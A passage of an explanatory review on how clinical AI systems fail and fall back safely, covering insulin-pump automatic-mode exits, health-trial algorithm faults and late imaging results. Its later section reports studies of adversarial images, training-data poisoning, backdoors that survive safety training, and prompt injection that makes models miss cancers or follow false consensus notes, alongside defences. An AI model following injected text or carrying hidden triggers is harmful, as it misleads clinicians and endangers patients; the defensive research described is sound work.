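| Glucose above 300 mg/dL for 1 hour, or above 250 for 3 hours | 359 | 30% |
| Pump at its maximum automatic rate for 4 hours, then Safe Basal for 1.5 | 194 | 16% |
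| Pump at its minimum automatic rate for 2.5 hours, then Safe Basal for 1.5 | 144 | 12% |
| User switched automatic mode off | 171 | 14% |
| User suspended the pump | 9 | 1% |
| Not identified | 317 | 27% |

In the first three rows, which make up 58% of the exits, the pump handed control to the user because glucose had stayed high or its insulin rate had been at a limit for too long. This is cautious, since either could mean a faulty sensor or a blocked tube. But it also means users often take over when their glucose is hardest to control.

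*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports that participants in a trial of a later system left automatic mode 1.2 times a week on average, often because of lapsed maintenance. About 0.5 exits a week happened because Safe Basal ran out after a missed calibration or an expired sensor, and another 0.3 because the user switched automatic mode off. A quarter of all exits occurred overnight. Sensors that need no routine calibration should prevent the exits caused by missed calibrations.

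The trial's safety record is reassuring. It covered more than 20,000 days of use, or around 3,000 exits at 1.2 a week. No participant developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, and the only episode of severe low glucose came before the main study phase. If none of the 3,000 exits led to serious harm, the rate of serious harm per exit is probably below about 1 in 1,000. But trial participants receive more support than most patients, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher.

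In everyday use, the average time in automatic mode is high. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports 94.1% among 4,120 users, who left automatic mode 0.9 times a week (0.4 exits triggered by the system and 0.5 by the user). An earlier study, *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children*, found a lower median of 80.6% in children aged 7 to 13. New users also need the fallback more often. In *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, children and adolescents had 8.4 exits a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 by the third month.

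Users of the 780G spent 5.9% of the week, or about ten hours, outside automatic mode. They left it slightly less than once a week, so each exit lasted about 11 hours on average, far longer than it takes to change a sensor. The time outside automatic mode varied widely between users, so a minority probably stayed in manual mode for days while most returned quickly.

The second is that these users wore a sensor only 92.2% of the time but were in automatic mode 94.1% of the time. The most likely explanation is that the system counts Safe Basal as automatic mode. If so, about three hours of partial outage a week is recorded as normal operation. *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* seems to have counted more strictly. In that trial, sensor readings were available 91.6% of the time, and the closed loop operated 90.2% of the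 time.

These figures don't capture sensors that give wrong readings. *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients* followed 18 inpatients, who spent a median of 95% of the time in automatic mode. Two consecutive scheduled finger-prick checks showed that one patient's sensor was reading between 75 and 175 mg/dL too low. Because readings were still arriving, there was no obvious trigger for the pump to stop, and it would have tended to give this patient too little insulin. On a 670G, the limit on time at the minimum insulin rate might eventually have ended automatic mode, but only after hours of undertreatment.

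### Glucose control during the fallback

It is harder to tell how much worse glucose control becomes during a fallback. In the ten-day initiation study, participants spent more time in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL during their first days in automatic mode than in the manual period. But the manual period always came first, when the pump was new to them, so growing familiarity with it may explain some of the difference. The one-year study found that children who used automatic mode more had lower HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over about three months, but families who are good at keeping the system running may also be good at managing diabetes in other ways.

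The trial of the later MiniMed system allows a rough estimate of how much time in range is lost when automatic control stops. Participants spent 82 more minutes a day in range during the main phase than during the run-in before it. If a full day without automatic control means 82 fewer minutes in range, ten hours without it each week would mean about 34 fewer minutes a week. The run-in is an imperfect substitute for a fallback, however, because it was planned, while many real exits from automatic control begin when glucose is already high.

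For the same reason, simply comparing glucose in automatic and manual mode would make the fallback look worse than it is. It would be fairer to compare the hours after a sensor expires with the same hours on that person's other days, because the expiry date doesn't depend on that day's glucose. The person would need to take finger-prick readings or wear a second sensor during those hours, since the first has stopped working.

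### Tossing a coin when the algorithm fails

Sending someone an encouraging message is far less risky than setting an insulin dose, so the fallback can be much simpler. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes two US trials in which an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each participant a message. Oralytics used data from an electric toothbrush to encourage 79 dental patients to brush their teeth well. It ran from September 2023 to July 2024, and each patient took part for 70 days. MiWaves aimed to reduce cannabis use among 122 people aged 18 to 25, who each took part for 30 days in spring 2024.

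Both algorithms used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a decision rule according to how well earlier decisions turned out. They kept learning during the trial, so corrupted data could spoil later decisions as well as the current one. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) describes the Oralytics algorithm as a form of Thompson sampling, which favours the option that seems better but sometimes tries the other. The team had already run a pilot version with 10 people, according to *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* (2024).

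Oralytics had three fallbacks:

1. If the phone could not communicate with the server, the app followed the latest schedule saved on the phone. The server planned all of a participant's remaining messages every morning, so a new participant's phone could hold 140 decisions.
2. If the server could not build that schedule properly, it decided each message at random, with a probability of 0.5.
3. If data were missing or malformed, the server stored whatever had arrived but did not learn from it.

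MiWaves had no saved schedule. If the decision rule failed, the server chose at random with the same probability. If the rule could not update, the server kept using the previous version.

A random choice worked here because either option was acceptable for every participant. It also kept the data useful, since researchers knew the probability behind each decision. A random choice would be unacceptable for a drug dose or a sepsis alert, but the fallback there should also be safe for any patient, because the software may have no information about the current one.

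All three Oralytics fallbacks came into use, and three faults triggered the ones in MiWaves. Trella and colleagues leave the number of times each layer ran to their supplement, but they describe the main faults:

| Trial | Fault | What participants received | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The algorithm crashed on two occasions | Messages from the schedule on their phones | Developers restarted it, and it was available the next day |
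| Oralytics | The server did not wait for every backup schedule to arrive | Blank schedules for some people | Staff noticed the lack of messages; fixed the next working day |
| MiWaves | The server ran short of memory twice | Possibly nothing, as the program that sends messages malfunctioned | More memory and an automatic warning |
| MiWaves | Memory ran out during a daily update | Decisions from the previous rule | The update succeeded the next day |
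| MiWaves | Staff removed fraudulent participants, but the algorithm still counted them | At least one person got the decision meant for another | Fixed within a day |

Both trials checked for an unreasonable number of messages, but the check missed the blank schedules because it covered only the algorithm's assignments, which were correct. Staff found the problem when they noticed how few messages were scheduled on the phones. For a head-CT tool, the equivalent safeguard would be to check the radiologist's worklist as well as the model's output.

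The memory problem was a common-cause failure. Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* that the MiWaves algorithm and the program that sent its decisions to the phones shared one machine. Nothing stopped one from using up the other's memory, and both crashed. The random fallback was part of the program that sent the decisions, so it was least likely to work when the whole machine was failing. Ghosh and colleagues recommend reserving resources for each component. The Oralytics schedule was safer in this respect because it was already on the phone.

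No fallback could have helped the participant who received a decision meant for someone else, because the software had produced a valid answer for the wrong person. In this trial, the result was at worst an unsuitable message, but the same error with prescriptions could be fatal.

How quickly a team can diagnose a fault also depends on how specific its checks are. The Oralytics team was short of time, so it used broad alerts, such as one alert for any failed communication with the server. These were quicker to build, but staff spent longer working out what had gone wrong. The MiWaves team learned from this and wrote more specific checks, which took more work at first but made repairs faster.

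Trella and colleagues studied software, so they don't report whether people brushed less or used more cannabis during a fallback. Comparing participants would also be difficult, because everyone in both trials received the intervention and there were few faults.

### When an imaging result comes too late

If an AI service returns a result after the doctor has decided what to do, the result cannot affect that decision. A late result is therefore a partial outage, even though the service is running normally and its server log would record a success.

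Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, studied a fracture detector at two Danish emergency departments. Results appeared an average of 8 minutes after the X-ray reached the image archive (range 6 to 23 minutes). If a doctor already had the X-ray open, the result did not appear until the doctor closed and reopened the image. The team and the manufacturer attributed this to the archive software but never found the reason.

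This tool's availability is zero for a doctor who looks at the X-ray and makes a decision after five minutes, and about 50% for one who decides after seven minutes, the median delay. The doctors who act fastest get the least help, and they may include experienced staff and those treating the most urgent injuries. Of the 56 clinicians who answered a survey, 21 gave the delay as a reason for not using the tool, and 14 said they did not trust its output.

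The Danish tool does have one good safeguard. It adds a marked copy of each X-ray it has analysed, with a red box around any suspected fracture. A doctor who knows to look for the copy can tell "no fracture found" from "not analysed yet".

Chatterjee and colleagues report faster results for their liver-screening service, with 94.9% of studies taking less than five minutes and the slowest taking 46.5 minutes. But about a fifth of the results were lost to network errors, so at most 79% of the analysed scans can have produced a usable result within five minutes. That falls to at most 25% of all the scans that initially seemed eligible. The reported times also exclude any delay before the first image reached the server.

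| What the hospital counts | Share of scans |
|---|---|
| Analysed scans with a turnaround under five minutes | 94.9% |
| Analysed scans whose results arrived successfully | 79% |
| Potentially eligible scans whose results arrived successfully | 25% |

All three figures cover the same 60 days. An engineer can use the first to judge whether the server needs more capacity. A radiologist deciding whether to rely on the service needs the last one, though the server rejected many of the missing scans on purpose.

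Google had similar problems several years earlier, when nurses in Thai clinics began using its model to screen eye photographs for damage from diabetes. Its researchers reported in 2020 that slow internet connections delayed the queue and that the model rejected photographs taken in poor light. The fallback was to refer the patient to a specialist. This was medically cautious, but it meant some patients faced another trip because of a bad photograph rather than a suspected eye problem.

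There is little evidence on whether delays change what happens to patients. At the Danish hospitals, a specialist team reviews the X-rays later and changes the treatment plan if necessary. It changed the plan for 7.7% of patients in February 2023, before the hospitals had the tool; 8.4% in February 2024, when the tool ran only outside the main working day; and 8.5% in February 2025, when it ran all the time. Chance could easily explain these differences. The tool's results may have arrived too late to help, doctors may have ignored them, or they may have made little difference even when doctors used them. Jul and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations because nobody recorded which patients' doctors had looked at the AI result.

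### Connecting the fault log to the patient

Most of these services could let hospitals count the patients treated without the AI result by adding a few entries to their logs. The FDA already recommends that closed-loop devices record every change of mode, every intervention by a clinician and everything the user enters. An imaging service could similarly record when the result became visible, whether the doctor opened it, and when the doctor made a decision. The hospital's count could then include patients who were treated without the result even though the server was working.

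The log also has to preserve the data the software had when it made its decision. Ghosh and colleagues describe a failure to do this in HeartSteps, an app that encourages exercise. When step counts arrived late, the algorithm used estimates. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, and researchers could no longer reconstruct why the algorithm had made some of its decisions. A hospital that lets late laboratory results overwrite the gaps in a patient's record would have the same trouble investigating a missed case of sepsis.

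Even with good logs, a single hospital would need a lot of downtime to detect harm. Suppose losing a fracture detector raised the share of readings needing correction from 5.7% to 8.6%, the difference seen in the Leipzig study. Researchers would need roughly 700 patients treated during outages to have a good chance of detecting that increase, even with unlimited comparison patients. At the Danish hospitals, that would take about 16 days of downtime. A hospital would have to pool its records with others or wait years.

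*Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence* describes a British trial that may provide some of this evidence. The trial began recruiting in January 2026 and switches a fracture detector on and off in alternate months at four NHS trusts. The researchers will record how long results take, how many suitable X-rays the software fails to process, and how many patients have an unnecessary appointment or return visit because of a misdiagnosis.

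They could then look at patients who got no AI result during a month when the AI was switched on. The analysis would have to separate network faults, which affect patients more or less at random, from X-rays that the software cannot process. Those X-rays may come from patients who had unusual injuries or could not keep still, and who might well have done worse with or without the AI.

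## Experiments that attack clinical AI, and the defences tested

The failures in the previous section were accidental, but researchers also make clinical models fail on purpose to learn how an attacker could do it and what might stop them. An attacker can alter an input slightly so that the model misreads it (an adversarial example), corrupt the data the model learns from or retrieves (data poisoning), or hide instructions in a scan or record that the model then follows (prompt injection). These attacks need different kinds of access, and a hospital has to recover from each differently.

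### Images altered by a few shades of grey

In an adversarial example, the attacker replaces an image x with x + δ, where δ is a small change to each pixel. To keep the change invisible, the attacker works within a limit, usually

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

If brightness runs from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.02 lets the attacker lighten or darken each pixel by at most 2% of the full range, or about 5 of 255 shades of grey. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change all of them at once.

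A simple model shows why such small changes matter. Suppose it multiplies each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image by either w or −w, then adds up the results. Adding random noise of size ε to each pixel typically moves the total by only about 224εw, because the changes mostly cancel out (224 is the square root of 50,176). An attacker who knows the weights can choose the direction of each change so that they all push the total the same way, moving it by 50,176εw, which is 224 times as much. Mercolli and colleagues cite a theory that real networks, though more complicated, behave enough like this sum to share the weakness. Other researchers have proposed different explanations.

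Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, attacked DenseNet121, a network that researchers often use for chest X-rays. They had trained it to sort X-rays into Covid-19, other pneumonia and normal. It classified 89.3% of 150 test images correctly, but only 62.0% after the weakest attack they tried, which had a perturbation size (ε) of 0.021. Healthy patients fared worst, with accuracy falling from 78% to 42%.

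In Gabriel and Yusuf's study, accuracy on attacked images was 34.7% with blurring and 61.3% with no defence, although blurring might be expected to remove the attacker's changes. This is poor evidence against blurring. The three diagnoses were equally common, so a model that gave every patient the same answer would score 33.3%, and the blur may have left the network unable to read any X-ray. Gabriel and Yusuf could have checked this by blurring unattacked images, but they report no such test.

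There are other reasons not to rely on the paper. It reports that three defences failed but gives results for only two. The network learned from only 600 images and soon classified all of them correctly, so it may have memorised them. It is also unclear whether the limit on ε applied before or after the software rescaled the images, so the largest change could have been about five shades of grey or about one.

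Gabriel and Yusuf also suggest that ordinary image compression and differences between scanners cause changes of a similar size, so clinical AI may already be failing in this way. That doesn't follow, because accidental changes, unlike an attacker's, mostly cancel out. Scanner differences can still harm a model, but a hospital has to measure that harm separately.

The attack would be hard to carry out in a hospital. Gabriel and Yusuf used the network's internal parameters, so somebody attacking a commercial product would probably have to build the altered image on a similar model instead. The attacker would also need to intercept the image between the scanner and the AI server. Mirsky and colleagues showed in 2019 that this was possible by hiding a small device on a hospital's network, with the hospital's permission, and intercepting CT scans. But somebody with that much access could also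 remove a flag from the worklist or file a scan under the wrong name without knowing anything about machine learning.

### Corrupting what a model learns

Data poisoning can happen years before a hospital buys a model, and the attacker never has to enter the hospital's network. Developers train large language models on text from the internet, so anyone who publishes false medical claims online might get some into the training data.

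*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues (2025) planted medical misinformation in 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to their test prompts increased by 4.8%. The effect was modest, but the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a hospital could not have used those benchmarks to tell the poisoned model from a clean one.

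An attacker can also poison the later stage of training, when a model learns to follow instructions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's answers whenever a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. This kind of hidden behaviour is called a backdoor. Without the trigger phrase, the model behaves normally and passes its tests.

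Hospitals that want to keep patient data on their own computers often use open models, which anyone can download, modify and republish. An attacker can change such a model's parameters directly instead of poisoning its training data. Goh and colleagues cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived all three main methods developers use to make language models safer. A hospital therefore can't assume that further training on its own records will remove a backdoor.

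Posting false claims online to poison a model's training data is easy, but the attacker can't be sure that a developer will collect them and can't control which hospital uses the resulting model. Poisoning is a more direct threat to a model that learns continuously from a hospital's own records, because anyone able to write in those records could influence it. For tools that retrieve documents or take actions, *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes prompt injection as often the more pressing danger. It works immediately on a model already in use.

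### Hidden text in scans and notes

A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to analyse as one stream of input, and cannot reliably tell them apart. If a referral letter contains an instruction to the model, the model may follow it.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on models that read both images and text. They asked each model to describe 18 images of confirmed cancers, including CT slices, endoscopy pictures and photographs of melanomas. In the attacks, they added text telling the model to report a healthy organ. They put this text either in the written prompt or in the image itself, where it was occasionally so small or faint that a person would probably overlook it.

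| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint text worked about as well as obvious text on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but much less well on the two Claude models. Newer models have long since replaced all four, whose miss rates were too high for clinical use even without an attack. The study had no images of healthy patients, so it can't show how often an attack would make a model report a cancer that isn't there.

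*Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks in both directions on four models, using 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies. The researchers added a false status message to the corner of the video, such as one reporting that an automatic system had found no bleeding. With the message on screen throughout, the accuracy of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell from 80% to 50%. The accuracy of GPT-o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24%, and to 44% when the message appeared in only the first frame.

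The false message could also make a model report bleeding that wasn't there. In ten clips without bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL was right 70% of the time without the message, but only 3% of the time when text on the screen said there was bleeding. Disguising the message as a routine equipment readout made it less effective on most of the models, but GPT-o4-mini-high did just as badly as with the obvious version. A surgical team might not notice the disguised message because they are used to seeing many readouts on the screen.

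Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed results. When bleeding was visible but the message denied it, Qwen's accuracy rose from 42% to 67%, while GPT-o4-mini-high's fell from 50% to 37%. The models also made mistakes in the intermediate steps, for instance about how much blood was visible, so a surgeon who read the reasoning to check the answer would find a consistent but false account.

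Some developers hope that several models discussing a case will catch each other's errors. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested two such systems on 591 questions from US medical licensing exams. They added one passage to each case that argued for a wrong answer. Some passages gave the model an order, while others read like clinical opinion, such as a note claiming that a team of specialists had agreed on a diagnosis. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the system changed a correct answer to the one the attacker had chosen.

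One system, MDAgents, assigns each case to a single model or a team, depending on how difficult the case is. With the Llama 3.3 model, attacks on MDAgents succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for Llama working alone. With a Qwen model, the figures were 26.8% and 28.7%. In the Llama teams, most members agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in nearly two thirds with one. Discussion can correct one member's error, but every member had read the same false passage, so this is another common-cause failure.

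In a working hospital, prompt injection requires less access than the other attacks. Clusmann and colleagues note that patients often bring scans from outside clinics on unprotected CDs, and that a malicious browser extension could alter what a doctor sends to an online model. Prompts could also be injected through imported notes and web pages. The surgical attack is less realistic because someone would have to intercept data between the endoscopy equipment and the model during an operation. Sakib and colleagues assumed that the false text was already in the record and did not study how it would get there.

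### Attacks outside research

It is hard to know whether anyone has used these methods against a clinical model in patient care. Zhang and colleagues say there is little evidence about how common prompt injection is or what harm it causes, and the experiments described here were all simulations.

There is better evidence of exploitable weaknesses. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, describe EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Copilot. A specially written email could make Copilot expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw became public and Microsoft patched it. Copilot is not a medical product, but hospitals are adopting assistants that read messages and records in much the same way.

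*Clinical-Protocol-Aware Cyber Resilience for Connected Clinical Technologies Under AI-Enabled Adversarial Conditions* (Patel, Kannathasan and colleagues, 2026) lists several US recalls from 2026. One was for a medical image viewer with a flaw that could expose login details and let an intruder alter data. A recall of this kind is evidence that an attack was possible, but not that one happened.

### Training a model to resist, and proving that it does

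Adversarial training prepares a model by attacking it while it learns. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ that make the model's error C as small as possible on the training examples. Adversarial training looks for

min over θ of [ max over δ in Δ of C(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where f_θ(x + δ) is the model's answer to the altered image, y is the correct answer and Δ is the set of changes that the attacker may make. For each image, the developer finds the permitted change that does the most damage, then adjusts the model to withstand it.

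Mercolli and colleagues note that this takes more computing power and lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary images. A hospital would therefore accept some extra mistakes every day to protect against an attack that may never happen. The protection also covers only the changes in Δ, so a model trained to ignore slight changes in brightness is not protected against a sentence printed in the corner of the scan. Mercolli and colleagues also note that researchers often find gaps in new defences soon after publication.

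A certified bound is stronger, because it is a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can alter the model's answer on a particular image. Suppose a model scores a head CT at 0.80 for "bleed" and 0.20 for "no bleed", and its developers have proved that changing every pixel by up to ε moves each score by at most 10ε. In the worst case, one score falls by 10ε while the other rises by 10ε. The answer can't change as long as

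20ε < 0.80 − 0.20, or ε < 0.03.

For a scan with scores of 0.55 and 0.45, the same calculation proves protection only against changes smaller than 0.005. The patients with the least certain results therefore get the least protection. The proof also does not show that the original answer was right, because a model can be consistently wrong. Developers can calculate such bounds for some models, but for a large network the bound may be too loose to be useful.

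### Checking where files come from

A digital signature lets a computer check that a file hasn't changed since a particular device or person signed it. If the scanner signs each image and the AI server verifies the signature, the server can detect any change an intruder on the network makes to the pixels. Signing doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, since the model analyses the same image with or without a signature.

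But a signature identifies the sender without showing that the content is safe. A referral letter containing a hidden instruction would carry a valid signature from the clinic that sent it. The hospital also has to decide what to do with unsigned files. Rejecting them would exclude scans from older scanners and many of the CDs that patients bring, while accepting them would let an attacker bypass the check by sending unsigned files. A reasonable compromise is to let radiologists read unsigned scans but not pass those scans to the model.

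Models need similar checks. Goh and colleagues want suppliers to document where a model came from, what data it was trained on and who has modified it since. They recommend that the hospital's security staff verify this record and test the model for backdoors before it goes into use. Staff could use the record to detect a swapped file, but not misinformation that the original developer had unknowingly collected.

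### Defences against prompt injection

Sakib and colleagues compared their new defence with seven existing ones. The table shows their results for MDAgents. The first two columns of figures give the attack success rate for each underlying model, and the last gives Llama's accuracy without attacks.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed, Qwen | Attacks that succeed, Llama | Accuracy without an attack, Llama |
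|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 60.9% | 81.4% |
| Warn the model about injected text | 18.7% | 61.1% | 78.8% |
| Repeat the task after the record | 25.7% | 55.5% | 78.2% |
| Mark where the record starts and ends | 27.8% | 62.0% | 80.2% |
| PromptGuard 2 (detects injected text) | 18.7% | 36.3% | 81.4% |
| DataSentinel (detects injected text) | 18.3% | 37.0% | 81.4% |
| PromptArmor (removes injected text) | 15.0% | 23.9% | 80.4% |
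| Meta-SecAlign (a model trained to resist) | not tested | 54.7% | 61.9% |
| Check opinions against the patient's findings | 3.7% | 7.4% | 81.2% |

Warnings and markers gave Llama almost no protection. The specially trained model had the worst trade-off, losing nearly 20 points of ordinary accuracy while still failing against more than half of the attacks. PromptGuard 2 and DataSentinel appear to have no drawbacks, but the system gives no answer when they flag a record, so an attacker could use them to stop it from answering.

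These defences mostly look for text that contains instructions. Sakib and colleagues identified the existing defence that worked best against each attack. With those defences, both attacks that used instructions failed, but the note about a specialist consensus still succeeded 31% of the time with Qwen and 44% with Llama. Real records are full of specialists' opinions, so the note contained nothing suspicious for a filter to detect.

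The new defence checks whether the evidence supports the opinion. A language model first separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from clinical judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgement supports the system's answer, another step checks every judgement against the findings alone. The software deletes those that fail, and the system decides again. In Sakib and colleagues' example, a false consensus note had led the system to recommend reassurance instead of preventive drugs for a newborn exposed to HIV. The check removed the note, and the system recommended the drugs again.

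The idea came from questioning models after they had followed an injected passage. When the researchers showed the same model the passage separately and asked whether the patient's findings supported it, the model rejected the passage 84–89% of the time.

This may explain why a similar safeguard failed for Clusmann and colleagues. They asked a second copy of each model to supervise the first and look for malicious content, and this did not protect Claude 3, GPT-4o or Reka Core. Their supervisor looked at the same doctored image as the model it was supervising. The checker used by Sakib and colleagues compares each opinion with findings from which the false text has, in most cases, already gone. A second opinion seems to help only when it rests on evidence that the attacker has not touched. (Telling the models to behave ethically did help one of the four. Successful attacks on Claude 3.5 fell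 from 64.8% to 27.8%.)

Sakib and colleagues report that their defence also held up against attackers who knew how it worked and attackers who rewrote the text after seeing the system's answer, which is a harder test than most defences face. However, the method assumes the patient's findings are true. An attacker who inserted a false blood result instead of a false opinion would probably get past it, although the result would have to fit the rest of the record to convince a doctor.

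The defence was also less effective outside multiple-choice exams. In a test with free-text recommendations, where another model judged the harm, it lowered the share of harmful answers in attacked cases from 27–33% to 12–20% across three systems.

### Checking answers and limiting actions

Another way to check an answer is to compare it with a trusted source of medical facts. According to the review that describes their poisoning experiment, Alber and colleagues used a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established links between drugs, diseases and other concepts. This check caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful.

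The false alarms could be a much bigger problem in a hospital. If half of the answers in the test were harmful, for example, the figures would mean that the check wrongly flagged about 21% of the safe ones. At that rate, if only 1% of a hospital's answers were harmful, about 96% of the flags would be false alarms, and staff would soon stop reading the flags. A hospital should measure the false alarm rate on its own clean cases before relying on the check. The database also has to be current, or the check will reject new treatments and approve outdated ones.

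None of these methods stops every attack, so it makes sense to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds. This matters most for agents, language models that can use other software to look things up, send messages or change records. Goh and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the permissions its task requires and having a clinician approve important actions. For example, an agent could draft discharge instructions and prepare a medication change, but a clinician would have to approve the change before it reached the patient's drug list.

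The limits on an agent have to be in the surrounding software, because an attacker who can mislead the model can also persuade it to ignore a written rule. Hidden text can't make an agent prescribe if its login has no permission to do so. Qi and colleagues also list sandboxes that isolate an agent from other systems, logs that reveal tampering, and a way to undo actions.

Approval takes staff time, and clinicians who come to trust an agent will read its drafts less carefully. The hospital should require approval for only a few actions that could do serious harm, and show the clinician the original findings beside the draft. Limiting an agent's actions reduces the harm but doesn't remove it, because an agent that only summarises can still mislead a doctor.

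### When to switch a suspect model off

A manipulated model can be worse than no model, even if it is right most of the time, because an attacker can concentrate its errors where they do the most harm rather than leaving them spread across patients as random errors are.

If a radiologist has 20 head CTs waiting and reads them in order of arrival, taking ten minutes over each, a patient with a bleed waits about 95 minutes on average for the radiologist to open the scan. If an attacker has changed the triage model to send bleeds to the bottom of the list, the wait is 190 minutes, plus ten more for every new scan placed ahead. The model might still sort the other 19 scans correctly, and its overall accuracy would look respectable.

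Waiting for proof is therefore a mistake when the fallback is safe. A simple rule is to switch the model off when

p × H > D,

where p is the probability that somebody has tampered with it, H is the harm it would do if they had, and D is the harm of working without it. If a manipulated triage tool would do 20 times as much harm as its absence, the hospital should stop using it as soon as the probability of tampering exceeds 5%. Nobody will know these values precisely, but the rule explains why a good fallback is also a security measure. Halving D halves the level of suspicion at which it is worth switching off.

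The hospital should decide in advance who can stop an AI system or switch it to its fallback mode. Security staff who discover a stolen password may not know which patients depend on the system, and a radiologist may notice strange results without knowing about the password. If the system only gives advice, either of them should be able to stop it immediately, without a manager's permission or fear of blame for a false alarm. If it controls a device that is treating a patient, security staff should first call a clinician to the bedside. But if the device is plainly doing harm, whoever is there should switch it to its fallback mode without waiting for the clinician.

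Calling the supplier is necessary but should not delay the decision. If only the supplier can disable the model, the hospital needs its own way to stop its results from reaching clinicians.

### Disconnecting more than the model

An attacker who reached the model may have reached other systems too. Patel and colleagues, who work mainly for the security company MediTechSafe, simulated an attack spreading among 100 imaginary devices and services in five clinical groups. The attacker took over an average of 36 of the 100 when there were few connections between groups, and 56 when there were more.

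In one version of the simulation, responders could isolate up to ten affected devices, starting with those most important to patients. Waiting two rounds of the attack before acting increased the team's measure of cyber exposure by 26% and its index of clinical impact by 24%.

These percentages are unsuitable for hospital planning because Patel and colleagues chose the probabilities themselves and state that they did not calibrate them against real hospitals or attacks. Their responders also know exactly which devices the attacker has taken over, which real responders would have to guess.

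The simulation's most important omission is the harm caused by isolating devices. It counts a device as disrupted only if the attacker has taken it over, so disconnecting a healthy device would add nothing to the measured clinical impact, and faster isolation can only look better. Patel and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that cutting off a device abruptly could interrupt monitoring or treatment, especially during a procedure. The case for weighing containment against care therefore rests on argument rather than on their results.

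One suggestion is to sort connections in advance into those that staff can block at once and those that need clinical agreement first. Staff can block the link from a triage server to its cloud supplier at once if radiologists can read every scan without it. The link that carries alarms from bedside monitors to the nurses' station needs clinical agreement, because cutting it may be right, but only after extra nurses have arrived to watch the patients.

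Disconnecting a device is different from switching it off, unless the device needs the network to work. A ventilator can usually keep delivering breaths without a connection, but a cloud model stops as soon as it loses one.

### Going back to a version that staff can trust

Rollback means replacing a suspect system with an earlier version. It is the obvious repair, but whether it works depends on the attack.

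| Attack | Does restoring the old model help? | What else the hospital has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Altered images | No, the model has not changed | Find where the intruder altered the images and recover the originals |
| Poisoned training data or a backdoor | Only if the old version predates the poisoning | Find the source of the bad data and check other models that used it |
| Swapped or edited model file | Yes, if the saved copy is genuine | Replace stolen passwords and check the alert thresholds |
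| Prompt injection | No, the model has not changed | Remove the text from every record, document store and saved conversation |

A hospital can recognise a genuine copy of a model by its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone edits even one character. It should keep the hash and a spare copy of the model where they can't be accessed with an administrator's ordinary password. The copy has to include everything that affects the output, such as alert thresholds, routing rules, instructions to the model and any documents it searches, because restoring the model alone could leave a tampered threshold in place.

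A safe version to restore is hardest to identify after a backdoor attack, because a backdoor causes no visible change when it is introduced. If the supplier can't say when the poisoning occurred, the hospital may have no safe version and have to keep using the fallback. Further training can't be relied on to remove the backdoor, because some backdoors survived it in Anthropic's research.

Before restarting the system, the hospital has to validate it again, and the usual accuracy test is not enough. In Alber and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned model passed the standard benchmarks. A random sample of cases is also unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger. If the trigger appears in one record in 10,000, a test of 300 records has a 3% chance of including it.

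A better test is to run a fixed set of old cases through the restored system and compare its answers with those from before the attack. If the model gives the same output each time, any difference needs an explanation, even if the new answer is correct. The hospital should add cases that imitate the attack, including false opinions as well as obvious instructions. It could then approve the restart through Goh and colleagues' process for new models, in which security staff confirm the model's origin and a clinical committee reviews its performance. Goh and colleagues advise investigating a model that fails late in these checks, not just rejecting it, because the failure may be a sign of a sophisticated attack.

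The hospital should work out the earliest date tampering could have begun and review all the model's results from then on, including those from before anyone became suspicious. It should start with results where a mistake would be most dangerous and the patient could still be treated. For the head-CT tool, these are the unflagged scans. Radiologists will have read most of them already, so the urgent task is to find any still waiting at the bottom of the list.

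## Experiments on models that abstain or hand cases to clinicians

A hospital that does not trust a model on every scan may still be able to use it on most scans if the model abstains or defers on those it is likely to get wrong. Abstention means giving no output, and deferral means passing the case to a clinician by a set rule. Both are fallbacks for one patient at a time, while the rest of the system keeps running.

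### When no answer is better than a guess

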